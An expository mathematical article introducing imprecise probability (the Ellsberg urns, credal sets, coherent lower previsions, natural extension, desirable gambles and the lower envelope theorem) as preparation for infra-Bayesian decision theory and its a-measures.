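# Imprecise probability and credal sets as preparation for infra-Bayesianism

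## Sets of probabilities and where infra-Bayesian theory uses them

Imprecise probability is a family of mathematical theories that represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers use it when the evidence is too limited to settle on exact probabilities. For instance, an engineer may know only that a part's probability of failure is between 1% and 5%. These theories often use the lowest expected payoff over the set where standard probability theory would use the expected payoff.

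Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that learn about an environment while acting in it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began it in 2020 as part of research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend) and built it on imprecise probability. Several of its objects are from imprecise probability but have new names, so someone who knows that theory already knows part of infra-Bayesianism.

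### The two-urn problem

Introductions to the subject usually start with a puzzle about bets that the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy's 2024 master's thesis, presents it with two urns. Urn I holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls, and urn II holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random from each urn, and four bets each pay $100: bet A if the ball from urn I is red, bet B if it is black, bet C if the ball from urn II is red, and bet D if it is black. The question is how much each bet is worth to you.

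Most people value A and B equally, value C and D equally, and value C below A. Suppose they value A and B at $50 each and C and D at $40 each. If money has linear value, no prior (the single probability distribution with which a Bayesian starts) can produce these values. If *q* is the prior probability of red from urn II, then C is worth 100*q* dollars and D is worth 100(1 − *q*) dollars. Together they are worth $100 whatever *q* is, but the values above add up to only $80. The colours don't have to be valued symmetrically for this to happen. As Kosoy points out, any choice of priors makes both pairs sum to $100, so no prior fits if the lower-valued of A and B is worth more than the higher-valued of C and D.

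An interval of probabilities does fit. Suppose the probability of red from urn II ranges over [1/2 − *t*, 1/2 + *t*], and the value of each bet is its lowest expected payoff over that range. The expected payoff of C is lowest when the probability of red is lowest, and that of D when it is highest, so both bets are worth 100(1/2 − *t*) dollars, or $40 when *t* = 0.1. For urn I the interval is the single point 1/2, so A and B are worth $50.

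The description of the urn doesn't determine *t*, though. Read literally, "unknown proportion" allows anything from no red balls to 100, so *t* would be 1/2 and both bets on urn II would be worthless, but people value them above zero. Ellsberg's own rule also had a free parameter, ρ. Moscati (2024) recounts in *Ellsberg 1961* that the rule gives weight ρ to the expected payoff under a best-guess distribution and weight 1 − ρ to the lowest expected payoff. With a best guess of $50 and a lowest value of $0, bet C is worth 50ρ, and ρ = 0.8 gives $40 again. The two methods give the same value whenever *t* = (1 − ρ)/2.

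In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that the choices in the puzzle are deliberate and orderly even though no probabilities can be inferred from them. The people he asked were mostly economists and decision theorists at seminars, and according to Moscati those who stuck to their choices after reflection included Leonard Savage, whose axioms the choices break. A minority preferred the unknown urn for both colours, a pattern that fits neither a single prior nor the rule of ranking bets by their lowest expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the majority pattern as robust across many experiments but cites later ones that found it rarer than people had supposed. It also reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people suspect whoever offers a bet on an unknown urn has an advantage, which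 a model with precise probabilities can represent. The puzzle therefore shows that sets of distributions can describe something single distributions cannot, but not that a rational agent needs them.

### The terms, with urn II as the example

The possible outcomes are red and black. A *probability distribution* assigns each outcome a non-negative number, and the numbers sum to one. With two outcomes, the probability *q* of one of them determines the distribution, so the space of all distributions is the line segment from 0 to 1.

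A *gamble* is a bounded function that assigns a payoff to each outcome, in units the agent values linearly. Bet C is the gamble worth 100 on red and 0 on black. The *expectation* of a gamble *f* under a distribution *p* is its probability-weighted payoff,

$$E_p(f)=\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)f(\omega),$$

which for bet C is 100*q*.

A set of distributions is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. The interval [0.4, 0.6] is convex; the two-point set {0.4, 0.6} is not, since it lacks 0.5. A set is *closed* if it contains the limits of all sequences inside it. The interval without its endpoints is not closed, and the practical symptom is that no distribution in it actually gives bet C an expectation of 40, although some come as near as you like. A *credal set* is a closed convex set of distributions over the same outcomes (non-empty, in everything that follows). For a credal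 set *K*, the *lower expectation* and *upper expectation* of a gamble are

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in K}E_p(f),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in K}E_p(f)=-\underline{E}(-f).$$

In betting terms, the lower expectation is the highest price at which the agent will buy the gamble, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which it will sell. With *K* = [0.4, 0.6] the numbers for urn II are:

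| Gamble | Payoff on red | Payoff on black | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet C | 100 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Bet D | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| C and D together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The most important row is the last, where C and D together are worth a certain 100 even though each has a lower expectation of 40. The distribution that is worst for C is best for D, and no single distribution is bad for both. Unlike expectations under a single distribution, lower expectations need not be additive, and the Ellsberg prices required this flexibility.

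*Knightian uncertainty* is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Urn II involves both. The draw is ordinary risk given the urn's composition, but the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the composition within the interval. This differs from having an exact *q* in mind and being unable to report it. If the agent had such a *q*, the rational choices would be those that maximise expected payoff under it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes (following Steele), no *q* makes the Ellsberg choices maximise expected payoff. At the extreme, the *vacuous* credal set contains every distribution on the outcomes, so its lower expectation is the minimum payoff.

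### Why closed and convex

Requiring sets of distributions to be closed and convex loses no generality for lower expectations, because any set has the same lower expectations as its *closed convex hull*, which is formed by adding all weighted averages of its members and then all limits. An average *r* = λ*p* + (1 − λ)*p*′ has expectation λE<sub>p</sub>(*f*) + (1 − λ)E<sub>p′</sub>(*f*), which lies between the expectations under *p* and *p*′ and so cannot fall below the smaller one. Adding limits cannot reduce the lower expectation either, because with finitely many outcomes, expectations vary continuously with the distribution. Enlarging a set also cannot raise its lower expectation, so the lower expectation stays the same.

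Suppose you learn that urn II has either 40 or 60 red balls, but not which. The set of probabilities that represents what you know is {0.4, 0.6}. Its convex hull also contains the values in between, such as 0.5, which you know to be false, but the lower expectation of bet C is 40 for both sets. (For a set that is not closed, the lower expectation is the greatest lower bound of the expectations.) Kosoy concludes that the two sets are equivalent for all practical purposes.

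That conclusion depends on the agent using the set only through its lower expectations. Two draws from the same urn, with the ball replaced in between, are independent whether *q* is 0.4 or 0.6. The probability of two reds is 0.16 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The half-and-half average gives two reds a probability of 0.26, but independent draws at 0.5 would give 0.25. So averaging can destroy independence even when it holds under every original member of the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* raises this as a puzzle for the philosopher Isaac Levi, who wanted convexity for a stronger reason than Kosoy's argument needs. He held that every average of two rival opinions is a possible way to settle the conflict between them.

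### A short history

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot even be ranked. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti tied probability to the price at which a person would take either side of a bet. He doubted that imprecision deserved its own theory. *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) quotes the comparison he and Savage later drew with a triangle, which has an area even if we know too little to work it out. Cedric Smith (1961) let the buying and selling prices of a bet differ, and in the 1970s Peter Williams developed that idea into a full theory with conditional prices. Arthur Dempster (1967) derived upper and lower probabilities from evidence that is compatible with several outcomes at once. Levi introduced the term "credal set" and defended convexity. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise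 Probabilities* (1991) combined much of this work, gave the field its name and became its standard reference. Statisticians working on robustness, the study of methods that survive errors in the assumed distribution, had also arrived at related ideas. In economics, Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951 that actions be ranked by their best and worst expected payoffs over a set of distributions, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms in 1989 for ranking them by the worst expected payoff alone.

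### What infra-Bayesianism is for

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. A Bayesian reinforcement learner starts with a class of hypotheses, each a complete description of how the environment behaves, and a prior over them. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is one of those hypotheses. If this assumption holds and the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability, a convergence theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the truth for the policy it actually follows. The theorem does not apply when the true environment is outside the class.

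Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a learner who believes that a sequence of flips comes from a coin with a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. This learner predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). If the flips strictly alternate, the prediction settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is tolerable. Suppose instead that each run is twice as long as the one before, starting with 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and 16 heads. The learner has then seen 21 heads in 31 flips and predicts heads with probability 22/33, or 2/3, just as a run of 32 tails begins. It makes the same kind of error at the end of every later run, and each time the error lasts longer.

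A bigger hypothesis class could capture this particular sequence, but enlarging the class runs into a limit that Gelb calls irreflexivity. An agent cannot specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own, and the real world contains the agent, along with other things at least as complex. Kosoy describes the Bayesian position as "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". A commenter on Gelb's post objected that learning does not always require simulation. Suppose an unknown function returns either the size of a graph's largest clique (a group of vertices all joined to each other) or the size of its largest independent set (a group with no two joined). Both are infeasible to compute in general, but one query on a graph with every possible edge shows which one the function returns. The reply was that the example is valid but contrived, and that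 no class that people can write down in practice, and that an agent can feasibly learn, will contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right, and it makes the argument depend more on the size of the world than on any theorem about self-reference.

The infra-Bayesian response is to let each hypothesis be a constraint on the world instead of a full description. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020; Diffractor is Appel's pen name) gives the example "every other bit is a 0". As a credal set, this is the set of all distributions over infinite bit sequences that give probability one to a 0 in every second place. The remaining bits are left open, and whatever produces them may be far more complex than the agent. A bet on 0 in a constrained place has a lower expectation equal to its full prize, and a bet on any unconstrained bit has a lower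 expectation of zero. The agent's class must still contain a true hypothesis, but this is easier to achieve when hypotheses are constraints. The true hypothesis must also be informative, since the vacuous credal set is always true and guarantees only the minimum payoff.

Gelb shows the difference with a bet against a good predictor, Omega. There are two yes-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Omega picks one, and the agent can bet on the answer, winning $1.10 or losing $1, or decline. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that how he bets has no influence on the answer. Whatever single distribution he holds, one of the two answers to the question asked has probability at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it. But Omega foresees Bob's bets and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would be right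 on both questions, which has probability 1/4. His real expectation is 1.10/4 − 3/4, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, holds the credal set that fixes the probabilities of the answers and leaves open how Omega picks. Any plan to bet on both questions has a negative lower expectation over that set, while declining has zero, so Ingrid declines. If Omega were picking at random, she would be giving up a small profit.

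Infra-Bayesianism takes its basic form of hypothesis from credal sets: a hypothesis is a closed convex set of distributions, and the agent judges a choice by its lowest expectation over that set. The theory then attaches a weight and a constant to each distribution. The constant records the payoff expected in the branches that the evidence has ruled out, so that choices made after the evidence agree with the plan made before it. Because of this addition, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that infra-Bayesianism is "not merely a direct application of credal sets". Some work in the programme uses credal sets without the weights and constants. In Kosoy's thesis, the agent repeatedly chooses among options, each with its own unknown credal set of outcomes, and the agent's benchmark is a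 lower expectation of the kind Walley studied.

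## Testing betting prices for sure loss and incoherence

For urn II, the credal set came from a description of the urn. Walley's theory starts instead with the prices at which someone is willing to bet, and derives the credal set from them. People can state prices that conflict, so the theory tests whether the prices avoid sure loss and whether they are coherent. It also has a method, natural extension, for working out what the stated prices imply about every other gamble.

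### Avoiding sure loss

Let the possible outcomes be *a*, *b* and *c*, and write a gamble as its payoffs in that order. A bet that pays 1 on *a* is then (1, 0, 0). A *lower prevision* $\underline{P}$ assigns a buying price $\underline{P}(f)$ to each gamble *f* in some collection, however small. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* defines this price as a supremum, so you commit to paying any amount below it, but not necessarily the price itself. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, the price is the event's *lower probability*.

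The tests assume three things about you. You refuse any transaction that loses money whatever happens. If you accept a transaction, you also accept any other that pays at least as much in every outcome. And you accept sums and positive multiples of transactions you accept.

Suppose your lower probabilities for *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. If you buy all three bets you pay 1.1, and exactly one of them pays 1, so you lose 0.1 whatever happens. Paying a little under each price doesn't help: at 0.29, 0.29 and 0.49 you still lose 0.07. In general, prices *avoid sure loss* if, for every finite choice of priced gambles $f_i$ and stakes $\lambda_i\ge 0$,

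$$\sup_{\omega}\sum_{i}\lambda_i\,[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)]\ \ge\ 0.$$

Each bracket is your net gain from buying one gamble at its stated price. With finitely many outcomes, the supremum is the largest value. In the example, when all stakes equal 1, the sum is −0.1 in every outcome.

Equivalently, prices avoid sure loss exactly when some distribution gives every priced gamble an expectation at least as high as its price. No such distribution exists here, because it would need probabilities of at least 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which add up to more than one.

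### Coherence

Now suppose you price the bet on *a* at 0.2, the bet on *b* at 0.3, and the bet on "*a* or *b*" at 0.4. Under the distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), each bet's expected value is at least its price, so there is no sure loss. But the first two bets together have the same payoff as the third, so you are already committed to paying up to 0.5 for a bet you priced at only 0.4.

Prices are *coherent* if no combination of accepted bets implies a better price than the one stated. Formally, for all priced gambles $f_0, f_1,\dots,f_n$ and all stakes $\lambda_0,\dots,\lambda_n\ge 0$,

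$$\sup_{\omega}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)]-\lambda_0\,[f_0(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_0)]\Big)\ \ge\ 0.$$

Setting $\lambda_0=0$ gives back the condition for avoiding sure loss, so coherence is the stronger requirement. For the prices above, if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the bets on *a* and *b*, $f_0$ is the bet on "*a* or *b*", and every stake is 1, the total is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 in every outcome, which violates the coherence condition.

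Incoherence can be harder to spot than this. In Miranda's example, a game-show contestant draws a green, red or black ball. One prize pays (10, 5, 0) for those colours in order, in thousands of euros, and another pays (0, 5, 9). The contestant will buy the first for up to 5 and the second for up to 4, but sell the second only for more than 6. Buying the first prize at 5 leaves the contestant with (5, 0, −5). Selling the second at 5 leaves (5, 0, −4), which is at least as good in every outcome. Since the contestant is willing to buy the first prize at 5, they should also be willing to sell the second for anything above 5.

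The coherence formula subtracts only one gamble. De Finetti's condition for single prices subtracts any number, because it requires you to buy and sell at the same price. Pelessoni and Vicig (2009), in *Williams Coherence and Beyond*, considered allowing two. If you have priced *f*, *g* and *f* + *g*, then buying *f* + *g* while selling *f* and *g* gives a constant gain of $\underline{P}(f)+\underline{P}(g)-\underline{P}(f+g)$, which therefore cannot be negative. Ordinary coherence already gives the opposite inequality, so the prices have to be additive, which leaves almost no room for a theory between Walley's and de Finetti's.

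If the priced gambles form a *linear space*, meaning that sums and real multiples of priced gambles also have prices, coherence is equivalent to three axioms, for all gambles *f* and *g* and all λ > 0:

1. $\underline{P}(f)\ge\inf f$ (you pay at least the minimum payoff);
2. $\underline{P}(\lambda f)=\lambda\underline{P}(f)$ (positive homogeneity);
3. $\underline{P}(f+g)\ge\underline{P}(f)+\underline{P}(g)$ (superadditivity).

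A linear prevision satisfies the third axiom with equality. If *f* pays at least as much as *g* everywhere, the first and third axioms give $\underline{P}(f)\ge\underline{P}(g)$, because *f* = *g* + (*f* − *g*). Similar reasoning shows that adding a constant to a gamble raises its price by that constant.

Coherence only tests whether prices are consistent with each other. Someone who values every gamble at its minimum payoff is coherent, however much evidence they ignore. Miranda reports that Walley considered the condition arguably too weak to fully capture rationality, and that one can add further requirements, such as symmetry.

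### Natural extension

Suppose someone now offers you the gamble (10, 4, 0), which you haven't priced. The *natural extension* $\underline{E}$ gives the highest price that your existing commitments force on you:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\sup\Big\{\mu:\ f-\mu\ \ge\ \sum_i\lambda_i\,[f_i-\underline{P}(f_i)]\ \text{ for some }\lambda_i\ge 0\Big\}.$$

The inequality must hold in every outcome. With finitely many outcomes and prices, this is a linear program, which means optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. There are two ways to solve it.

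The first is to search over distributions. Minimise $10p_a+4p_b$ subject to $p_a\ge 0.2$, $p_b\ge 0.3$ and $p_a+p_b\ge 0.4$, with probabilities that are non-negative and sum to one. The third price adds nothing, since the first two already make $p_a+p_b$ at least 0.5. The distributions that remain form a triangle, and a linear quantity reaches its minimum over a triangle at a corner:

| Corner (*p<sub>a</sub>*, *p<sub>b</sub>*, *p<sub>c</sub>*) | Expectation of (10, 4, 0) | Expectation of "*a* or *b*" |
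|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8, 0) | 5.2 | 1 |
| (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 8.2 | 1 |

The price of (10, 4, 0) is therefore 3.2. The last column shows that natural extension raises the price of "*a* or *b*" from 0.4 to 0.5.

The second way is to search over combinations of bets. Ten units of the bet on *a* cost 2 and four units of the bet on *b* cost 1.2. Together they pay exactly (10, 4, 0), so you are committed to a price of 3.2. Taking expectations on both sides of the inequality under (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) shows that no other combination can justify a higher price. The left side becomes 3.2 − μ. The right side is at least zero, because under this distribution none of your stated prices exceeds the expected payoff. So μ is at most 3.2. The two programs are *duals* of each other, and a solution to one proves that the other's solution is optimal.

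Bets don't always reproduce the gamble exactly. The selling price of (10, 4, 0) is the highest expectation in the table, 8.2. Selling at that price leaves you with (−1.8, 4.2, 8.2), while buying six units of the bet on *b* for 1.8 leaves you with (−1.8, 4.2, −1.8). You accept the purchase, so you must accept the sale, which pays the same on *a* and *b* and 10 more on *c*.

Natural extension gives the lowest coherent prices that are at least as high as the stated ones, so it repairs incoherence with as little added commitment as possible. It cannot repair a sure loss. With the earlier prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, buying λ units of each bet loses you 0.1λ in every outcome, and you have agreed to do this for any λ. However much you overpay for another gamble, a large enough λ makes this accepted loss worse, so the formula gives every gamble an infinite price. The test for sure loss therefore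 comes first.

### Desirable gambles

You can also describe your beliefs by listing the gambles you would accept for nothing, without naming prices. Wheeler, in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability*, gives four axioms for such a set *D* of *desirable gambles*. It contains no gamble that can lose but never win. It contains every gamble that never loses, though some authors leave out the zero gamble. It also contains every positive multiple of a member and every sum of members. The buying price of *f* is the supremum of the amounts μ for which *f* − μ is in *D*.

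These axioms make *D* a convex cone. In the running example, the gambles that never lose generate the cone together with two bets at their stated prices, (0.8, −0.2, −0.2) for *a* and (−0.3, 0.7, −0.3) for *b*. The gamble (10, 4, 0) minus its price of 3.2 is (6.8, 0.8, −3.2), which is ten times the first bet plus four times the second.

A gamble is *almost desirable* if it becomes desirable once you add any positive amount to it, however small. Miranda shows that coherent sets of almost-desirable gambles, coherent lower previsions and credal sets correspond one to one, so they are three descriptions of the same beliefs. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) use this correspondence in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, where an agent with a given credal set accepts every gamble whose lower expectation is at least zero.

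The original set *D* can contain more information than the lower prevision, because it also records which gambles on the surface of the cone you accept. *Exchangeability and sets of desirable gambles* (2009) proves that the lower prevision determines that surface. However, the lower prevision does not determine which parts of the surface belong to *D*. In an example from *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015), two people have the same prices for every gamble on a fair coin, including conditional prices, but differ in their preferences about winning or losing 1 on the toss.

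The difference matters most after an event of probability zero. Suppose two people are both certain of *c*. Each has the credal set containing only (0, 0, 1), prices every gamble at its payoff on *c*, and accepts any gamble with a positive payoff there. Among gambles that pay nothing on *c*, the first person accepts those with *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) ≥ 0 and the second those with 3*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) ≥ 0. Both sets of accepted gambles satisfy the axioms. A bet on *a* at price μ, with the money returned if *c* occurs, is the gamble (1 − μ, −μ, 0). The first person pays up to 0.5 for it and the second up to 0.75, so they have definite but different opinions about how likely *a* is if *c* is false. Their shared credal set doesn't determine either opinion, because conditioning (0, 0, 1) on "*a* or *b*" means dividing zero by zero.

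According to *Irrelevant and independent natural extension for sets of desirable gambles* (2014), conditioning lower previsions on such events also need not give a unique coherent answer, and Walley proposed desirable gambles as the remedy in 2000. A credal set is enough when every possible observation has a positive lower probability.

### Conditional prices: Williams and Walley

A conditional price $\underline{P}(f\mid B)$ is what you would pay for *f* in a deal that is cancelled and refunded if *B* doesn't happen. Williams's coherence condition, as Pelessoni and Vicig state it, multiplies each bracket in the coherence formula by 1 if its conditioning event happens and by 0 if not. It takes the supremum only over outcomes where at least one of those events happens. Otherwise an outcome that cancelled every bet would give a gain of zero, and the prices would pass automatically. In the running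 example, a price of 0.1 for *a* given "*a* or *b*" fails. You already pay 0.2 for the outright bet on *a*, so you should pay at least 0.2 for the conditional bet, which differs only in refunding you on *c*.

Walley's condition requires the conditioning events to come from partitions (sets of events of which exactly one happens). It lets you combine bets on all the events of an infinite partition at once, and so requires conglomerability, which a later section covers. The two conditions agree when the partitions are finite. When they are infinite, Williams's is more permissive, and it guarantees that coherent conditional prices are the lowest values over a set of precise conditional expectations and that they extend to further gambles. Both guarantees can fail under Walley's condition. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2017) defines conditional prices as coherent if some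 coherent set of desirable gambles produces them, which is equivalent to Williams's condition.

### The objection from forgone gains

A coherent agent may refuse both to buy and to sell, and so can miss a sure profit. In the running example, you buy the bet on *a* below 0.2 and sell it above 0.7, and you buy the opposite bet, on "*b* or *c*", below 0.3. If someone offers to sell you each bet for 0.45, you may refuse both, even though buying both costs 0.9 and pays 1 whatever happens. An agent with a single distribution would buy at least one, because the two probabilities sum to one and so at least one exceeds 0.45.

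Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, distinguishes avoiding sure losses from accepting combinations of bets that are certain to gain. The first requirement implies the second if you must take one side or the other of every bet, but not if you may refuse both sides, so Walley's coherence adds the second requirement. A coherent agent therefore buys the two bets when they come as a package for 0.9. The freedom to refuse also makes interval prices safe. If you had to sell whatever you declined to buy, someone could make you sell the bet on *a* at 0.25 and the opposite bet at 0.35, so you would collect 0.6 and pay out 1.

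Wheeler grants that a rational agent with separate buying and selling prices may forgo a sure gain, but replies that not being obliged to trade is different from being obliged to abstain. Between 0.2 and 0.7, your prices leave the choice about *a* open. This reply is weaker for an agent that follows maximin, the rule infra-Bayesian agents use. At 0.45, the bet on *a* has a lower expectation of −0.25 and doing nothing has zero, so maximin requires the agent to abstain. If the agent knows that both offers are coming, it can compare whole plans, and buying both guarantees 0.1. The objection therefore holds only when the second offer is a surprise. In that case the agent does forgo a sure gain, partly because it doesn't commit to a single distribution.

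### What infra-Bayesian papers use

Infra-Bayesian papers generally start from the set of distributions and skip the prices. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) define credal sets directly, calling them "imprecise beliefs", and evaluate functions by their lower expectations. Kosoy's thesis on bandits does the same. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites Levi and Walley for the older theory but justifies maximin by axioms about preferences. These definitions include no test for sure loss or coherence and need none, because a minimum of expectations always satisfies all three coherence axioms, so natural extension would change nothing.

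Gelb's essay, the first part of the sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, motivates the theory with a thought experiment in which Bob bets against the predictor Omega. The sequence's overview calls this "Dutch-booking Bayesians", but a Dutch book is a set of bets that loses for certain, and Bob loses only on average. His prices come from a single distribution, so they are coherent and would pass Walley's tests.

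General infradistributions, which add weights and constants to distributions, need not pass these tests. Aryal and colleagues value a gamble *f* by the lowest value of $\lambda E_\mu(f)+b$ over a set of a-measures, each made up of a distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant *b*. They normalise the set so that a certain 0 has value 0 and a certain 1 has value 1. For example, a set could contain one a-measure with weight 2 and constant 0, and another with weight 0 and constant 1. It satisfies both conditions, since min(0, 1) = 0 and min(2, 1) = 1. But it gives a certain payoff of 1/2 the value min(1, 1) = 1, and anyone who paid close to 1 for that payoff would be sure to lose money. Positive homogeneity and superadditivity fail too. The constant can include reward from ruled-out branches, so the value is not a price for the gamble alone, and these failures are not a mistake in the theory. The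 betting interpretation and Walley's three axioms apply to crisp infradistributions, which are equivalent to credal sets, but not to infradistributions in general.

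## Converting between lower expectations and convex sets of measures

The minimum of expectations over a credal set is always a coherent lower prevision. Every coherent lower prevision is also such a minimum, by the *lower envelope theorem*. You can therefore describe the same beliefs with a functional (a rule that gives each gamble a number) or a set of distributions, whichever is easier. Infra-Bayesian theory has a similar theorem for a wider class of functionals, and both proofs use the same geometric fact about hyperplanes.

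### The lower envelope theorem

Let *M* be the set of linear previsions under which every priced gamble has an expectation at least as high as its price. As Miranda states the theorem, the prices are coherent exactly when

$$\underline{P}(f)=\min_{p\in M}E_p(f)\quad\text{for every priced gamble } f.$$

With finitely many outcomes, linear previsions are probability distributions. *M* is closed and convex because each price contributes one linear inequality. Pelessoni and Vicig consider a theorem like this useful because it gives an easy way to construct coherent prices, by taking a minimum over a set, and because it lets us use known facts about ordinary expectations to prove facts about lower previsions.

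For the proof, suppose there are finitely many outcomes and every gamble has a price. (If only some gambles have prices, natural extension gives prices to the rest without changing coherent ones.) Write *p* · *h* for the sum of *p*(ω)*h*(ω) over the outcomes, and let *D* be the set of gambles with a price of at least zero. Homogeneity and superadditivity make *D* a convex cone. Pick any gamble *f* and let *g* = *f* − $\underline{P}(f)$. Subtracting a constant from a gamble lowers its price by that constant, so *g* has price zero and is in *D*. For every ε > 0, *g* − ε has price −ε, so it is not in *D*.

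1. The gambles *g* − ε form a ray that never meets *D*. In a finite-dimensional space, some hyperplane separates any two convex sets that don't meet. So there is a nonzero vector *p* with *p* · *h* ≥ *p* · (*g* − ε) for every *h* in *D* and every ε > 0. Letting ε shrink to zero gives *p* · *h* ≥ *p* · *g*.
2. *D* contains the zero gamble, so *p* · *g* ≤ 0. It also contains 2*g*, so *p* · *g* ≥ 0. Hence *p* · *g* = 0, and *p* · *h* ≥ 0 for everything in *D*.
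3. A bet on a single outcome never loses, so it is in *D*, and *p* therefore has no negative entries. Rescale *p* so that its entries sum to one. It is now a probability distribution.
4. For any gamble *h*, the gamble *h* − $\underline{P}(h)$ has price zero and is in *D*, so $E_p(h)\ge\underline{P}(h)$. This puts *p* in *M*. And *p* · *g* = 0 means that $E_p(f)=\underline{P}(f)$, so the minimum over *M* equals the price.

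In the example with outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*, the gamble (10, 4, 0) has a price of 3.2, so *g* is (6.8, 0.8, −3.2). The vector from step 1 is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), which gives *g* an expectation of 1.36 + 0.24 − 1.6 = 0.

Separation also shows that different credal sets have different lower expectations. If a distribution *q* lies outside a credal set *K*, a hyperplane strictly separates them, and its coefficients define a gamble whose expectation under *q* is below its minimum expectation over *K*. So the conversion loses no information in either direction.

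### Reading off the vertices

The credal set in that example is the triangle where $p_a\ge 0.2$, $p_b\ge 0.3$ and $p_c\ge 0$. Its vertices, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.8, 0), are the distributions where two of these inequalities hold with equality.

To convert back, take the lowest expectation over the vertices. All three give *a* at least 0.2 and *b* at least 0.3, and they differ only in where they put the remaining 0.5. Hence

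$$\underline{E}(f)=0.2f(a)+0.3f(b)+0.5\min\{f(a),f(b),f(c)\}.$$

The stated prices fix half of the probability, and the other half goes to whichever outcome pays least. For (10, 4, 0) this gives 2 + 1.2 + 0 = 3.2, as before.

A credal set calculated from prices can contain distributions that your other knowledge rules out. In Miranda's game show, the contestant prices the prizes (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 9), for green, red and black, at 5 and 4. The resulting credal set has vertices (0, 1, 0), (0.2, 0.8, 0), (5/9, 0, 4/9) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). Miranda then supposes that the urn holds ten balls and lists the twelve compositions that fit the prices. The highest probability of green is 1/2 over these compositions but 5/9 over the credal set, so the two aren't quite equivalent, although Miranda treats them as if they were. Knowing the number of balls therefore raises the price of a bet against green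 from 4/9 to 1/2.

### From distributions to a-measures

Kosoy and Appel developed their sets independently, before learning about imprecise probability. Each member of their sets is an a-measure, which consists of a probability distribution, a weight and a constant. We can multiply the weight into the distribution and write the a-measure as a pair (*m*, *b*), where *m* gives each outcome a non-negative weight and *b* is the non-negative constant. The value of a gamble *f* is then *m*(*f*) + *b*, where *m*(*f*) is the weighted sum of the payoffs.

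As an example, take two outcomes, 0 and 1, and two a-measures. *A* has weights (0.9, 0.1) and constant 0. *B* has weights (0, 0.5) and constant 0.5. Together they give

$$h(f)=\min\{0.9f(0)+0.1f(1),\ \ 0.5f(1)+0.5\}.$$

In the original version of the theory, payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

**Upper completion.** Different sets of a-measures can agree on the value of every gamble, so the theory needs a standard representative. Taking the closed convex hull is enough for credal sets, but not for sets of a-measures. For example, let *C* be the a-measure with no weight on either outcome and a constant of 1. *C* values every gamble at 1, and *A* never gives a higher value because payoffs don't exceed 1, so adding *C* to the set changes nothing. But no a-measure can be added to *A* to get *C*, because the difference has negative weights (−0.9, −0.1) and constant 1.

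This is why the theory uses *signed a-measures*, which can have negative weights as long as the constant is at least as large as the total size of those weights. A signed a-measure gives every gamble a value of at least zero, so adding one to a member of the set never lowers that member's value for any gamble. The *upper completion* of a set contains every sum of a member and a signed a-measure. For a closed convex set, the upper completion is the largest set that assigns each gamble the same value as the original set does.

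**Minimal points.** Upper completion makes the set infinite, but most of its members are redundant. A *minimal point* is a member that you cannot write as another member plus a nonzero signed a-measure. The minimal points alone determine every value, and two closed convex sets with different minimal points give different values to some gamble. In the example, the minimal points are *A*, *B* and the averages between them. For a credal set, they are its distributions, each paired with a constant of zero. The theory requires minimal points to be ordinary a-measures, with no negative weights.

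Finding a minimum never requires a minimal point that is an average of other minimal points. The software agent that Aryal and colleagues built therefore stores only the extreme minimal points, here *A* and *B*, just as one can store a polygon by its corners.

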